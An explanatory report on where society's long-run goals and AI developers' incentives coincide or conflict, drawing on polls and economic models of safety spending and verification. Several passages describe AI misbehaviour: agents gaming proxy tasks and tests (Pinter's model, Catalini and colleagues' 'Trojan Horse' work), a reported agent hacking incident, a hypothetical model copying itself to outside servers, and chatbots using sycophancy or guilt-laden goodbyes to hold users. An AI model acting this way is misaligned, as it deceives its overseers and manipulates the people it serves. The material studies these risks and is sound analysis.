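# Where society's long-run goals and the incentives behind AI development coincide or conflict

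## What does society want in the long run, and what drives AI development?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work which once needed human thought, such as writing a program, reading a medical scan or choosing which news story to show a reader. American and Chinese companies train almost all of the most widely used AI models, mainly to earn revenue and attract investment. Governments buy, fund, restrict and compete over the technology for their own reasons. The results also matter to everyone else. In the long run, people want to keep running their own lives, be able to find out what is true, and see humanity survive. The incentives behind AI development, meaning the rewards and penalties that influence what people, companies and governments do, sometimes support these goals and sometimes conflict with them.

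### Three long-run goals

Autonomy is people's ability to form their own aims and act on them, individually and through self-government. If police cameras can identify everyone at a demonstration, some people who would have marched will stay at home, which reduces their autonomy. People can also lose autonomy privately and voluntarily. An analyst who lets a chatbot draft every judgement may, after a few years, struggle to make one unaided. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence for policymakers, researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy for people's interactions with AI systems, which makes the effects hard to measure. The report discusses autonomy partly in terms of competence, the capacity to reason in an informed way, and partly in terms of authenticity, which suffers when something distorts how a person forms beliefs and values.

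Epistemic quality is how well people and institutions can form true beliefs, notice errors and settle disagreements by evidence. AI can raise it, for instance by explaining a diagnosis in words a patient understands. AI can also lower it in ways that are easy to miss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers retrained language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard tests were close to those of more reliable models.

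Long-term survival means that humanity avoids both extinction and any permanent loss of its ability to shape its future. An AI model that speeds up vaccine design may also help someone with little training engineer a pathogen, which is an obvious danger. Humanity could also permanently lose the ability to shape its future without anyone dying, for example under a worldwide dictatorship that used AI to find and silence every opponent, generation after generation.

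These goals can conflict. Suppose a government fears an engineered pandemic and uses AI to read every message and track every order for laboratory supplies. It would probably catch some plots that today's police would miss, which would lower the risk of catastrophe. But the government would also have a record of everything its critics say. Citizens who knew this would organise less freely, and the rulers could use the record to stay in office. If such regimes covered the world and nobody could ever remove them, the surveillance would have defeated the goal of survival as well as that of autonomy.

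Milder conflicts between these goals are more common. When researchers publish the exact way to trick a model into giving weapons advice, colleagues can check the finding, but attackers can also use it. A school that makes pupils write without AI protects their ability to think independently but overrides what many of them would choose. The goals also depend on each other, since people whose judgement has weakened supervise AI poorly in a hospital or a power grid. For that reason, some researchers expect institutions to become less accountable over time, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats such society-wide effects as highly speculative.

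### Incentives, and a test for them

The commercial incentives are revenue, market share, investment and talent, and each affects the others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, a rate that multiplies it by about 150 in four years. Few young companies can cover that from sales, so most need investors, who look for a growing share of the market. The companies also need scarce researchers, many of whom want to work where the computing power is. A company whose new model is clearly weaker than its rivals' can lose revenue, market share, investment and talent all at once.

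Governments instead seek military advantage, economic growth and control at home. US President Donald Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development, arguing that China would gain an advantage, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Growth brings tax revenue and votes. Control at home matters most to rulers who fear their own citizens, but any interior ministry can use software that reads faster than its staff.

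An incentive coincides with one of society's goals when it leads an actor to serve that goal even if no one requires it. For example, a bank will drop an AI model that leaks account numbers, so the developer has reason to fix leaks even without a law. If the most rewarding action sets the goal back, the incentive and the goal conflict, and somebody has to change the rewards or impose a rule.

An actor may also be indifferent because it gains nothing either way. A likely example comes from Müller and Spielkamp's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper of the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch. The organisation studied safeguards against election misinformation during regional elections in Germany and national elections in Switzerland, and found that the safeguards did not reliably recognise regional candidates. No company seems to have profited from that gap, and protecting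 regional candidates was probably worth very little to a firm with customers worldwide. Indifference is easier to fix than conflict, since a modest rule or bad press may be enough.

The test is hard to apply because companies already work under laws and the threat of lawsuits, so nobody can directly observe what they would do without them. The best evidence comes from how companies behaved before a rule took effect, or how they behave where it does not apply. A "yes" also does not always show that incentives coincide with the goal. The people in charge may be doing the right thing at a loss, out of conviction, in which case the good conduct lasts only while they remain in charge and can afford the loss.

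### Aligned with whom?

In AI research, alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend for it. Korinek and Balwit (2022) point out in *Aligned with Whom?* that many definitions don't specify which people. A system has direct alignment when its goals fit those of its operator, the person or organisation that builds and runs it, regardless of its effects on anyone else. It has social alignment when its goals fit those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

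Korinek and Balwit give the example of Mark, who builds a recommendation model for a social network and sets it to maximise users' engagement, which it does. Mark then learns that the model has sharply increased political polarisation, and he leaves it running. The model is directly aligned but not socially aligned. In a second version of the example, Mark is dismayed by the polarisation. Direct alignment has then failed too, because Mark gave the model too narrow a goal and got a result he did not want.

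The software and the harm are the same in both versions, and only Mark's wishes differ. Better engineering helps if Mark is dismayed by the harm, but if he shrugs, society needs a law, a social norm or a change in what is profitable. Incentives therefore matter even if researchers solve the technical problem completely. Customers who find that an AI assistant books the wrong flights will switch to a competitor, so developers have a commercial reason to work on direct alignment, at least for failures that customers can see. But most of the people whom polarisation hurts are not Mark's customers. The harm to them is what economists call an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the decision.

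Progress on direct alignment can make matters worse for society. A surveillance system that does exactly what a government ministry wants is more dangerous to dissidents than one that keeps failing. Korinek and Balwit suggest that many forms of mass surveillance may do so much harm that no benefit justifies them. They still accept some externalities. An AI system that creates a great deal of value but displaces some jobs may well be worth having, if society would choose that balance.

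### Who speaks for "society"?

Society may have no single preference. Suppose three voters rank three policies for powerful AI: compulsory licences, voluntary standards and a ban. The first voter ranks them in that order. The second prefers standards, then a ban, then licences, and the third prefers a ban, then licences, then standards. Majorities of two to one then prefer licences to standards, standards to a ban, and a ban to licences, so each policy loses to another. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785. Kenneth Arrow showed in 1950 that it extends far beyond majority voting. With three or more options, every method of combining individual rankings into one consistent ranking either breaks one of a few modest conditions or lets a single person dictate the result.

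Korinek and Balwit conclude that people who cannot agree on a full ranking of outcomes may still agree, or nearly agree, that some outcomes are worse than others. An AI system counts as socially aligned if its choices never contradict that partial ranking. Human rights work similarly, fixing a few entitlements and leaving the rest open. Larger groups tend to agree on less, so humanity will agree on only a few such comparisons. Companies and countries are groups too, and an AI system can serve a company's workers, shareholders and suppliers well while harming everyone else.

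The same paper includes a warning for anyone who claims to build AI on humanity's behalf. A perfect altruist in charge of a system would solve the problem of social alignment, but only while the altruist is right about what society wants. The altruist becomes a dictator once they are wrong about this and no democratic process exists to correct the mistake.

Opinion polls give a rough idea of where people nearly agree. The AP-NORC Center, a polling body of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, about a quarter thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) chose "too fast". About eight in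 ten adults said it was extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. According to Fortune, slightly fewer than half gave the same importance to competing with China, the reason Trump gives for not slowing down.

The main evidence on survival is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, which included the question "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Of the respondents, 38% said they were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, reads the combined 73% as the share who believe the risk exists. That reading is reasonable, but the question measures worry, and a person who puts the chance at one in a hundred can sensibly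 be very worried. The question also had no neutral middle option. When the Pew Research Center offered one in a question on general feelings about AI, 37% of respondents chose it. The timing may also have affected the answers, since the poll followed public warnings about out-of-control AI agents.

The Quinnipiac University Poll also asked which worried respondents more, and 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose AI agents acting by themselves. Only 24% had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies. When asked about making developers meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", 86% supported it and 9% opposed it. This is perhaps the most informative question, because it is easy to favor safety when no drawback is mentioned, though slower AI is still a vague drawback. Asked what the companies should do next, 47% wanted them to slow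 down, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found the same preference for slowing over stopping.

So Americans nearly agree on safety standards and human control, but they agree much less on how far to go. Their views also change. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023. By 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals and was 44% among conservatives.

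Americans are a poor sample of humanity. Gallup polled 37 countries and in 34 of them found more adults with positive than negative feelings about AI (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful, a pattern Gallup named the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). Polls also can't include people who are not yet born, who have the most to lose from a permanent mistake.

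### The dispute over long-term framing

Some critics think that talk of humanity's long-run future is part of the problem. Müller and Spielkamp criticize longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions made now, and the habit of treating AI that exceeds human abilities as inevitable. They argue that once people assume such AI is coming, the debate narrows to how to align it, and citizens stop asking which systems they want, who should build them and under what constraints.

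They also object that multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by a practically endless line of future generations gives a result that outweighs every present concern, including human rights violations. The 1% comes from polling experts about something that has never happened, so it isn't an observed frequency. Müller and Spielkamp add that the framing suits AI companies, because their profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't. Either way, a company can present itself as responsible by funding safety research while it avoids answering for harms it is causing now.

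The point about inevitability is a good one, and the Americans who told pollsters that companies should slow down or stop evidently still see a choice. The objection to the arithmetic is weaker. Even counting only the about eight billion people alive today, a 1% chance of killing everyone comes to 80 million expected deaths, and caring about that requires no theory of the far future. The 1% estimate may be wrong, but that uncertainty doesn't justify treating the risk as zero.

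Experts who look only a few years ahead also think the danger is not negligible. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey in which 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk over a five-year horizon. It used the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings, read each other's reasons and may then revise. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if organisations and governments carry on as they are. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, but it could also mean a loss of more than $100 billion, which is far short of extinction. The percentages are averages of personal judgement, so they are open to the same criticism as any other expert poll.

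The five risks the panel ranked most severe included dangerous AI capabilities, weapons, competition between developers or states, the centralisation of power, and false information. The last two are close to AlgorithmWatch's own concerns. Müller and Spielkamp themselves describe how rights violations could erode democracy and leave society unable to deal with threats to its existence. On their account, defending democratic institutions helps society survive.

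Müller and Spielkamp's charge of convenience holds if the only response to long-term risk is more research, but not if the response is compulsory testing or a slower schedule, which both cost a developer money immediately. Long-term work takes resources from present problems only if its funding would otherwise have gone to them. Müller and Spielkamp cite $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research, but they don't show that the money would otherwise have gone to the harms they care about.

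The two camps are closer on accountability than their quarrel suggests. Saeri and colleagues consulted experts, who judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to these risks but assigned most of the responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The people likely to suffer most of the harm are therefore not those with the most power to prevent it.

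## When does profit lead a developer to protect society?

Developers are in the best position to prevent AI accidents, but prevention costs money. A company that cares only about profit will pay for it if an accident would cost it enough, or if customers will pay more for a safer product. At least one of these conditions often holds for everyday failures, such as a chatbot that quotes the wrong refund terms, but much less often for catastrophes, because most of the damage falls on people who never did business with the company.

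### One safety measure, two calculations

Suppose a safety measure costs C and lowers the probability of an accident by d. The accident would cost society D in total, and L is the part of D that the firm itself would lose. On average, then, the measure saves society dD and saves the firm dL. It may also change the firm's profit in other ways, for example by attracting cautious customers. If P stands for that extra profit, society wants the measure when

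dD > C

and the firm buys it when

dL + P > C.

Suppose a firm could spend $5 billion on testing and security to lower the chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The disaster would cost society $10 trillion and wipe out the firm, which is worth $1 trillion. Society's expected gain from the spending is $10 billion, twice the cost. The firm's expected gain is only $1 billion, which would leave it $4 billion worse off on average. A firm guided by profit would therefore decline, even if everyone there were careful and well informed.

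Suppose the programme also brings in $6 billion of profit, perhaps because hospitals and banks sign up once they see the test results. The firm would then gain $7 billion from a programme that costs $5 billion, so it would buy it. It would do so even if its managers never thought about the disaster, since the new profit alone covers the cost. But the protection depends on customers staying interested. If the extra profit fell to $3 billion, the firm's total gain would be $4 billion and it would drop the programme, although the danger to society had not changed.

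P can also be negative. If a measure delays a launch by three months, the firm loses three months of sales and perhaps some customers to a rival. Society's calculation leaves P out because part of it may be business taken from other firms. If customers get something of real value for their money, the calculation should include that value.

### Why the firm loses less than society

Four things keep L below D: harm to outsiders, bankruptcy, short horizons, and buyers who can't see how safe a product is.

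*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) separates accidents that hurt a company's customers from accidents that hurt third parties. Trout works for an AI insurance company, so has a stake in the subject. If a coding agent introduces a bug that shuts down a client's platform, the client can demand compensation, cancel its contract and warn others. If a model under test copies itself to outside servers and commits cybercrimes, the victims have no contract with the developer. A person whose face appears in AI-generated sexual images, an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, has none either. Liability law can make the developer pay for some of this harm, but only if victims can show whose system caused it, which is hard when the harm is spread thinly across many people or appears late.

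An accident at one AI developer can also harm its competitors. Trout expects that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident at an American nuclear plant, would damage the whole industry's reputation. The company that caused it would bear only its own share of that damage.

Bankruptcy sets an upper limit on L. In the example the firm is worth $1 trillion, so its owners cannot lose more than that. A court could order it to pay the full $10 trillion, but victims or taxpayers would bear the other $9 trillion. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof, and raising the damages it owes does not make it more careful. Trout cites studies of environmental damage, including Boomhower's work on drilling companies, as strong evidence that firms take less care when bankruptcy protects them. Boomhower also found that compulsory insurance helped.

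One complication for the theory is that safety spending is slightly cheaper for the owners of a nearly bankrupt firm, because the money might otherwise have gone to the firm's victims. This hardly matters for rare disasters. If the chance of an accident is one in a thousand, the discount is a tenth of a cent on the dollar.

More importantly, bankruptcy also costs owners their future profits. Trout describes a model by Evans and Gilpatric in which the effect on a firm's care depends on what threatens the firm most. If lawsuits are the main threat to its survival, the firm may take even more care than a company with unlimited funds. If poor earnings are the main threat, it takes less care than its limited assets alone would predict. A start-up that loses billions of dollars a year probably worries more about earnings.

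Trout asked whether the leading developers could pay a $20 billion claim, which is about the most that insurers will cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could. Trout thought many start-ups might go bankrupt, and was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which could perhaps raise more money from investors. Those finances date from 2025, and the largest start-ups have grown a great deal since. Trout had previously argued that the industry's main problem was judgment-proofness, meaning that developers can't pay in full for the harm they might cause, and was surprised to conclude that other distortions matter more. That conclusion is reasonable for a $20 billion accident, but none of these companies could pay for a $10 trillion one.

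If a company expects the government to rescue it because the economy depends on it, as large banks did before the 2008 financial crisis, its owners have even less to fear from a disaster.

Short horizons matter because companies give less weight to losses that come later. A company that requires a 10% annual return treats a loss of $1 trillion in twenty years as equivalent to about $149 billion today. In the example, this would reduce the firm's expected gain from the safety programme to $149 million, down from $1 billion. Managers may look even less far ahead because they hold their posts for a few years and report earnings every quarter, so preventing a very rare accident does little for their careers.

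The last problem affects both L and P. Suppose a seller spends $20 per customer on testing that is worth $50 to each customer. Customers would pay for the testing if they could see the difference, but if they can't, the tested product sells at the same price as the untested one and the careful seller earns $20 less per customer. After a failure, customers may also be unable to tell which product caused it, so the careless seller keeps their business. Independent certificates and a good reputation can help, although in the studies Trout reviews, reputation works less well as competition increases.

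It is uncertain how much all this lowers safety spending at AI companies. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market. The case relies on economic theory and patchy evidence from other industries. For instance, one study that Trout cites found more investment in pollution control in industries with fewer competitors, but later work contradicted it.

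### When customers do pay

The market does better with small, frequent failures. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a single AI developer that sells access to its AI to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, but in the main version of the paper's model the developer pays nothing directly.

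The developer first decides how much to spend on safety training and then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies can add safety training of their own before they compete for customers. More training data reduces accidents, with diminishing returns.

Competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profit. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs, which lets it take customers from the others. These gains cancel out across the group, but each agency has reason to seek them. The agencies may still spend less than is best for society, because the public's interest differs from the industry's combined profit.

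The developer, by contrast, may spend too little because it has to share the benefit. Suppose extra safety training costs it $6 million and would save the agencies $10 million. If the developer can negotiate only half of the saving, it would receive $5 million and lose $1 million overall, so it skips the training, although the two sides together would have gained $4 million. So even when the victims are paying customers, the company with the most control over the model may not earn enough from making it safer. Tsoy's model covers only lower-impact errors that more training data can reduce, and leaves out catastrophes.

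### Can prices restrain a misaligned AI agent?

In the discussion so far, the firm has controlled what its AI does. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) asks what markets can do when the firm lacks that control. Pinter is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. The paper uses a general-equilibrium model, in which wages, prices and everyone's choices adjust until they are consistent with one another.

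Each firm in the model hands its computing capacity to an AI agent, a system that acts with little supervision. The agent splits the capacity between useful work and a proxy task, which produces apparent success that the owner doesn't want. For example, a coding agent might concentrate on passing performance tests instead of writing software that works. The agent's objective includes both the firm's expected profit and the agent's score on the proxy task. The owner knows this but can't control the split. Each extra unit of capacity diverted to the proxy task adds less to the score than the last, so the agent diverts capacity until one more unit would reduce expected profit by as much as it adds to the score.

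Price changes discourage the diversion of AI capacity from useful work. With the values in Pinter's main illustration, halving every firm's useful capacity cuts output by about 13%. The scarcity makes one more unit of useful capacity worth about 59% more to a firm, even if wages stay the same. But wages fall, because firms with less useful AI want fewer workers and the number of workers is fixed. Lower wages bring the increase to about 74%. This draws capacity back to useful work, but only because the agent's objective gives some weight to profit.

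Pinter then adds harm to others. As the agents together divert more capacity, a common loss that destroys part of the economy's output becomes more likely. Pinter cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A common loss reduces profits but not proxy scores, since an agent can pass a test today whatever happens to the firm's income later. As the risk rises, useful work becomes less rewarding compared with the proxy task, so the agents divert more capacity and the risk rises again.

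This feedback can produce two stable outcomes from the same technology and objectives. In the illustration, a common loss destroys 99% of output. If everyone expects agents to divert about 3% of capacity, the chance of a common loss is about 14%, firms can expect to keep about 86% of their profits, and useful work is rewarding enough that agents do divert only about 3%. If everyone expects 87%, the loss is almost certain, firms can expect to keep about 2% of their profits, and agents have so little to gain from useful work that they do divert 87%. A third equilibrium, at about 35%, is unstable. Expectations that start slightly below it fall to 3%, and those that start slightly above it rise to 87%.

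Owners also choose how much AI capacity to install, and in the version with one industry they install too much. Each owner allows for its own exposure to the common loss but takes the probability of that loss as given, because one firm's capacity barely changes it. This is the gap between L and D again. Each owner also overlooks that when all firms expand, they bid up wages, which makes useful work less profitable and encourages diversion. In a numerical example, owners install 1.0 units of capacity when about 0.86 would be best for people. The wage effect disappears if firms hire their workers before the agents divide up the capacity, but the effect of shared risk remains.

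With two industries, owners can also install too little AI. Suppose one industry makes software and the other makes devices, and consumers need both. More AI in the device industry makes devices plentiful and software relatively scarce, so the price of software rises. Useful work in software becomes more profitable, and software agents divert less of their capacity away from it. In Pinter's example, software agents divert about 61% of their capacity and device agents only 0.25%, so the improvement in software outweighs the extra diversion in devices. Device makers are not paid for this benefit, so they invest too little. A small expansion of AI in devices made people better off in 25 of the 27 combinations of settings Pinter tried. The benefit disappears if consumers can easily substitute one good for the other.

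A tax on AI capacity would therefore help in software and do harm in devices. A small, equal tax on both raised welfare in all 27 cases because the gain from restraining software was larger than the loss from restraining devices.

Owners can also pay to check their agents' work, for example with hidden tests, but more checking doesn't always leave people better off. When all firms check more, useful output and wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and undoes some of the improvement. Moving a little money from new capacity to checking does help, because it reduces diversion and the shared risk while leaving useful output about the same.

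Nobody has measured how large these effects are. Pinter asked AI models for parameter values. Recent versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok each gave three assessments of an imaginary population of 10,000 software firms over one year. Their central estimates imply that agents divert between 1% and 6.6% of capacity, that the chance of a common loss is between 0.1% and 1.3%, and that no second equilibrium exists. The models also supplied 36 scenarios, two of which imply chances of loss of about 68% and 83%.

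These figures are guesses by the kind of system whose behaviour is in question. As Pinter acknowledges, low diversion was mostly an input to the exercise, so the result is no reassurance that diversion is low. It does suggest that feedback from shared risk adds little to diversion that would be low anyway, at most 0.13 percentage points in the central estimates.

### What if checking costs too much?

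In Pinter's model, diverted capacity shows up as lower profit. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, examine a more worrying case, in which bad work looks like good work until much later. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.)

Their argument compares the cost of having an AI agent do a task with the cost of having a person check the result. The agent's cost falls as computing power grows, while checking costs more when the checker's wage is higher or mistakes take longer to appear. Suppose an engineer charges $10,000 to judge whether a landfill site will leak, and an agent does the job for $10. If an expert could check the agent's answer for $500, a sensible company would pay for both the agent and the check. But leaks may take ten years to appear, and a thorough check might cost $20,000.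 The company would then choose between the engineer and an unchecked agent, and the unchecked agent is the profitable choice if the neighbours would suffer most of the damage.

Catalini and colleagues call the result a "Trojan Horse" externality, meaning work that meets the measured target but not the purpose behind it. In their model, its size is the amount of work agents do, multiplied by the misaligned share and by the share that nobody verifies. If agents do 1,000 tasks, a tenth of the work is misaligned, and people fail to verify 40% of it, then 40 bad results go undetected. If the agents do 10,000 tasks and people fail to verify 70%, the number rises to 700, even though the misaligned share is still a tenth.

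A company's spending on verification depends on the fraction of the damage it bears. In the example of the $5 billion safety programme, that fraction was L/D, or one tenth. As the fraction approaches zero, so does spending on verification. Verification also produces tools and knowledge that help other companies check their own agents, and the company that paid for it gets little of that benefit. Catalini and colleagues conclude that companies will buy too little verification whenever they bear less than all of the damage from a failure.

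In Pinter's model, owners may even buy slightly too much verification if the shared risk is absent, because each overlooks how checking by all of them raises wages. The papers differ because they include different side effects. In Catalini and colleagues' model, one company's checking makes everyone safer, whereas in Pinter's it benefits others only by reducing the shared risk. The argument that firms will spend too little on verification seems stronger for AI agents that can damage systems outside the firm.

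Catalini and colleagues expect the problem to grow, because companies that automate junior work stop training the people who could later have checked it. A second AI model can do the checking cheaply, but it may miss the same errors as the first, in which case the company becomes more confident even though the system is no safer.

Catalini and colleagues' gloomier predictions depend on verification remaining limited by human time, which is no longer the case in some fields. Software can check every step of an AI-written mathematical proof without a person reading it. They accept that proofs are easy to verify, and see the greatest danger in work such as corporate strategy and economic policy, where results take years to appear. They only sketch this part of their model, leaving the full derivation to a later version. Still, a developer deciding whether a new AI model is safe to release faces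 a similar difficulty. Tests can catch many flaws quickly, but some may appear only after millions of people have used the model and the developer has collected the revenue.

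## Do products that users like leave them in charge of their decisions?

Products that users like mostly seem to leave them in charge of their decisions, but a user's approval is weak evidence that a product does so. People can enjoy a product while slowly becoming dependent on it, or learn a great deal from one they feel lukewarm about. AI companies can measure enjoyment much more easily than dependence or learning.

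### From a thumbs-up to a trained model

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to forgive her brother. The chatbot could call him toxic and draft a message cutting him off, or it could ask what she would like the relationship to be in five years. If she is angry, she may well prefer the draft and give it a thumbs-up. The company can record that rating, whether she returns the next day, and how long she stays.

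Such signals influence the product in two ways. In training, people compare answers, and developers build a second model, called a preference model, to predict which answers people will prefer. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well on that model. In product design, a company can try two versions of a feature and keep the one that brings more users back. If people approve of verdicts more than questions, the chatbot will give more verdicts, even if nobody intends any harm.

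The woman may regret the message a month later, or gradually stop thinking such matters through for herself, but her thumbs-up stays in the data. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) calls this reliance on immediate preferences "alignment myopia."

### What 1.5 million conversations contained

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Sharma, McCain and colleagues, is the largest attempt to measure the problem. It analysed 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot service. Anthropic has a stake in the answer, two of the four authors worked there, and its own models did the grading.

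The researchers looked for three dangers. A user might come away with false beliefs, substitute the AI's moral judgement for their own, or let the AI take over actions that depend on their values, such as ending a relationship. They called this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows what the user did next. A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then graded the rest for each danger, from none to severe. For actions, "severe" meant that the user had handed over many decisions in several areas of life.

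Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential for false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. That would still be 76,000 a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations. Counting moderate cases as well, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on health involved at least one of the dangers, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use. The overall average is therefore a poor estimate of the risk for someone who mainly asks for personal advice.

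Some users sent romantic messages exactly as the AI had written them and came back for another. A few later said the words didn't feel like their own. Signs of actual harm involving false beliefs appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of actual harm involving actions appeared in 0.018%. Both figures are probably too low, since a user who regrets a message may never return to say so.

The grading was also imprecise. The model came within one level of a human grader more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "moderate" as agreeing with "severe". Severe cases are so rare that a few false alarms can change the total considerably, so the rates are best read as rough orders of magnitude.

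Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three dangers got a larger share of thumbs-ups than average. Ratings were also above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs, but well below average when users had acted against their own values, often with signs of regret.

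That contrast suggests that users give lower ratings when they notice harm before rating. A man who believes that his neighbours are spying on him, after a chatbot agreed that they were, sees no reason to complain. False beliefs most often came from flattering agreement, which researchers call sycophancy.

Each rating also covers a whole conversation, so a user may be rewarding a useful paragraph rather than the verdict that followed. Nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer, and a thumbs-up doesn't show whether they would still want to hand over the decision after reflection, as some people would. The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed.

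It is also unclear how far training amplifies the problem. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to get a model to take over the user's decisions, generated 32 answers to each, and picked the answers that a standard preference model scored highest. This barely changed the share of disempowering answers. The preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, was therefore less of a problem than raw ratings would suggest, but it didn't correct the behaviour.

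### Apps that make it hard to say goodbye

The conflict is clearer in companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends, romantic partners or confidants. They earn money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases, all of which tend to grow when users stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested what six popular apps do when a user tries to leave. The researchers sent each app 200 goodbyes, each after a short AI-written chat.

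In five of the apps, 37% of the replies used emotional pressure, such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something. The rate ranged from 13.5% at Chai to 59% at PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did this. It is run by a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose.

To test whether the pressure works, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot built for the study. Each participant then said goodbye and received one of six replies at random. After a neutral reply, people stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. When the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The difference in messages was 1.31 standard deviations, which is very large for a single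 sentence. When the chatbot pretended to grab the user's arm, people stayed for 63 seconds. Enjoyment explained none of these effects. Curiosity explained much of the response to the promise of one more thing, and anger led some people to send extra messages.

The extra time was still under a minute and a half, and the participants were in a paid study. The experiment shows that the tactics delay users from leaving, but it doesn't show that they create a lasting habit.

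Users may quit apps that use the cruder tactics. De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 other people one of the replies each and asked whether they would stop using such an app. Intention to quit averaged 74 on a 100-point scale after the arm-grabbing reply and 46 after a neutral goodbye. After the teaser it averaged 43, which was not significantly different from neutral. If people do as they say, competition will discourage the cruder tactics but not the most effective one.

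In a longer trial, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues studied how attachment develops (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). They assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of one model whose manner ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. Participants chatted for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. On a 100-point scale, they rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session and 4 points more engaging by the twentieth.

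Attachment, by contrast, increased over the month. Users of the warm versions reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and this sadness grew mostly in the final week, when they were about to lose access. The month of use had no discernible benefit for their psychological or social health. A developer that trained on first-session ratings would therefore overestimate users' later enjoyment of a warm model and fail to detect their attachment.

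Other evidence is less worrying. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with the companion app Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. They found no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a follow-up four weeks later found the word games more habit-forming than the chatbot. A trial of this size could miss a modest effect, and people who seek out a companion chatbot may respond differently from those assigned one.

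*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 people who had chosen to use Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with the chatbot predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. But almost two-thirds of the sample had dropped out, and unhappy people may be more likely to keep using a companion. Together, these studies are fairly good evidence that some users become attached to warm chatbots without being helped by them, but weak evidence that the chatbots make the average user lonelier.

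### Does help today cost skill tomorrow?

People can also lose control of their decisions by losing the ability to make them. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 participants. In the second, people worked through fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning. On the last three problems, people who had used the assistant solved 71%, compared with 77% for those who never had it. The gap was wider on a reading test, at 76% compared with 89%.

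The gap in the first experiment, 57% against 74%, probably exaggerated the effect. The researchers excluded people who couldn't do basic fractions, but such people in the AI group could avoid exclusion by copying the assistant's answers. The evidence on giving up is mixed. In the first and third experiments, people who had used AI skipped significantly more problems once it was gone, but in the second the difference could easily have been due to chance.

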